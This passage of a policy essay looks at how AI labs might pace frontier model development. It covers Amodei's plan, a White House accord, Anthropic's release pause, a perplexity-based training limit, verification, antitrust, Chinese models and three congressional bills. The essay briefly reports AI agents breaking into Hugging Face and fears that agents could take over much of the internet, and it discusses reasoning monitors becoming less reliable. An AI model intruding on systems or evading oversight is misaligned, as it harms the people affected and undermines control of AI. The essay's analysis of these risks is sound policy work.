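A few days later, Amodei (2026) published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two new reasons for slowing down were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that labs leave enough time to make each model safe, not that they stop training models.

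Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which it committed to doing unilaterally. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordinating the pace of progress would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The game supports this claim for competition between participating labs, but a lab outside the agreement could still take their customers.

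Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft welcomed the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was ahead at the time. The leading company gains the most from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. Amodei may be sincere, but this advantage is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

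On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Under this accord, a lab that held back a model would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

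On 30 November, Anthropic took further steps without waiting for its competitors. Besides delaying its next model's training, it paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is to last until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse, according to Parekh. Anthropic could still sell Fable 5.2. This goes further than its S-1, which warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors but did not commit it to holding back alone.

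Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security researchers can use it during that time. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerously capable systems, as he optimistically supposes, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months. He can ask for a longer wait in law because every American lab would have to observe it.

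In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that acting alone can also benefit a lab. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often take more interest in the practice. In the game, better recruitment would add to the profit from holding. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that practices spread this way but thinks even the best of them are far from adequate. Better recruitment also seems unlikely to make up for billions of dollars in lost sales.

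### Pachocki's limit on training

In November, Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits they would not cross until researchers were better able to understand and monitor their models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the calculation takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

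**Log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)**

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and better models score lower. Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at scores around 0.68 to 0.70, and the usual methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. One condition for going further might be a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer view of its progress.

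The scores are hard to compare because labs divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 7. A lab that divides the passage into 10 tokens would report 0.70 per token, and one that divides it into 13 would report 0.54. Labs could avoid this by reporting scores per character on an agreed set of texts.

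Labs could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Pachocki himself lists other difficulties, including that perplexity does not capture progress made after pretraining, such as through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and that it could form part of a wider agreement.

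A limit on training, unlike a limit on sales, would save a lab the cost of training a stronger model, but it would also leave the lab without that model for its own research.

### How could labs check on each other?

Anyone can see whether a competitor is selling a new model, so an agreement not to sell one would be easy to monitor. But the race would continue inside the companies, because each lab would have a strong reason to keep improving its models if it expected the agreement to end.

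An agreement would therefore have to cover training and internal use, which outsiders cannot easily see. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks, are meant to solve this problem. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed law would require labs to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government or licensed testers block training as well as release.

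Evaluators could check computing records and ask staff what the machines were doing, but this would only work if they knew about all the machines. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. Governments could compare a lab's chip purchases with the data centres it had declared, but they would find it much harder to notice a better training method that needed fewer chips.

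Labs also need to agree on what they are checking. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the obstacle to pacing is that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. The Anthropic Institute wanted any pause to specify what would start it, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

US competition law bans some agreements between competitors whatever their purpose, including agreements to restrict output. An agreement among labs not to sell their best models might fall under this ban. Even a sincere agreement could resemble a cartel, because the labs might charge more for old models and spend less on developing new ones. If each lab in the game saved $2 billion this way, it would earn $11 billion when both held back, compared with $10 billion when both released and no accident happened.

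For most other agreements, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead doubts that safety would count as a benefit. When engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused.

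Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how labs coordinate. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other labs pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if they all make a formal agreement. The features that would make an agreement reliable, such as checks and consequences for breaking it, would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal deal.

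*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of antitrust action might deter even beneficial cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the legal uncertainty by issuing guidance on cooperation for safety, and by June they had opened an inquiry into agreements between competitors. Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying the same law is not a conspiracy.

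### Chinese open-weight models

An agreement between American labs would not bind Chinese ones. If the American labs stopped improving what they sold, customers could eventually switch to a Chinese open-weight model that was just as good and probably cheaper. By Raschka's figures, the best one was 93 days behind in early December. On tests with private questions, open-weight models in general have lagged by eight to ten months. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

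These estimates suggest that American labs could hold back together for about three months without losing many customers to Chinese models. A year-long pause would be much riskier commercially. It would also do less for safety, because criminals could use a comparable open-weight model once one was available. The Anthropic Institute warned that a slowdown which let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

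The gap might close more slowly during a pause if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, because they would have no newer American models to copy. But they could keep improving by their own methods.

Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on this point, reports that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls. Export controls would not affect models that people have already downloaded, but they could make it harder to train the next ones.

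A deal with China would address the objection more directly. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls in early October for cooperation on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

### Three bills in Congress

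Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the provisions that matter most to a lab deciding whether to hold back.

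| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on the cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Small, because rivals could usually keep selling |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model goes on sale | Larger, because every lab would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside labs, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on capability growth | Potentially the largest, but delayed |

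Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that was more cautious than its competitors would still lose customers to them unless the regulator also blocked the competitors' models. The MONITOR Act would protect the cautious lab better, but only if approvals took about the same time for every lab. A frontier model typically keeps first place for about 41 days, so a lab whose approval took six weeks longer than a rival's could miss its whole time in the lead. Requiring approval before sale also doesn't settle what labs may do with their models internally.

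The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a joint limit, because it would let the government restrict how quickly every lab's models improved. Liability would also make labs count harm to other people when deciding whether to release a model. In the game, a 1 percent chance of having to pay $400 billion would add $4 billion to a lab's expected loss, just enough to cancel what it gains by releasing when the other lab does. But Anthropic has less than $400 billion in cash, and a bankrupt company pays only part of what it owes.

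Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, after labs had probably released many more models. Until then, labs would have to rely on voluntary restraint.

### Paying labs to hold back

A government could reward labs for holding back instead of punishing them for releasing. It could pay a lab a fixed fee, as Britain does for antibiotics, for as long as the lab kept a model off general sale. In the version of the game with accidents, a payment of slightly more than $4 billion would have the same effect on a lab's choice as a penalty of that size.

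The government could pay less by making the payment conditional on both labs holding back. Just over $3 billion each, or a little over $6 billion in total, would then be enough to stop either lab from breaking the agreement. But if one lab expected the other to release, it would expect no payment and would release too.

Nobody appears to have proposed such payments for frontier models. Amodei's principles for legislation do not include them, and neither do the main provisions of the three bills. The payments would be hard to defend politically, because taxpayers would be giving billions of dollars to some of the world's most valuable companies for building models too dangerous to sell. They could also encourage labs to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, or to build more models that are dangerous. A government could limit this by paying only for models that independent evaluators had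 judged dangerous, and by requiring labs to stop training stronger models while they received the money.
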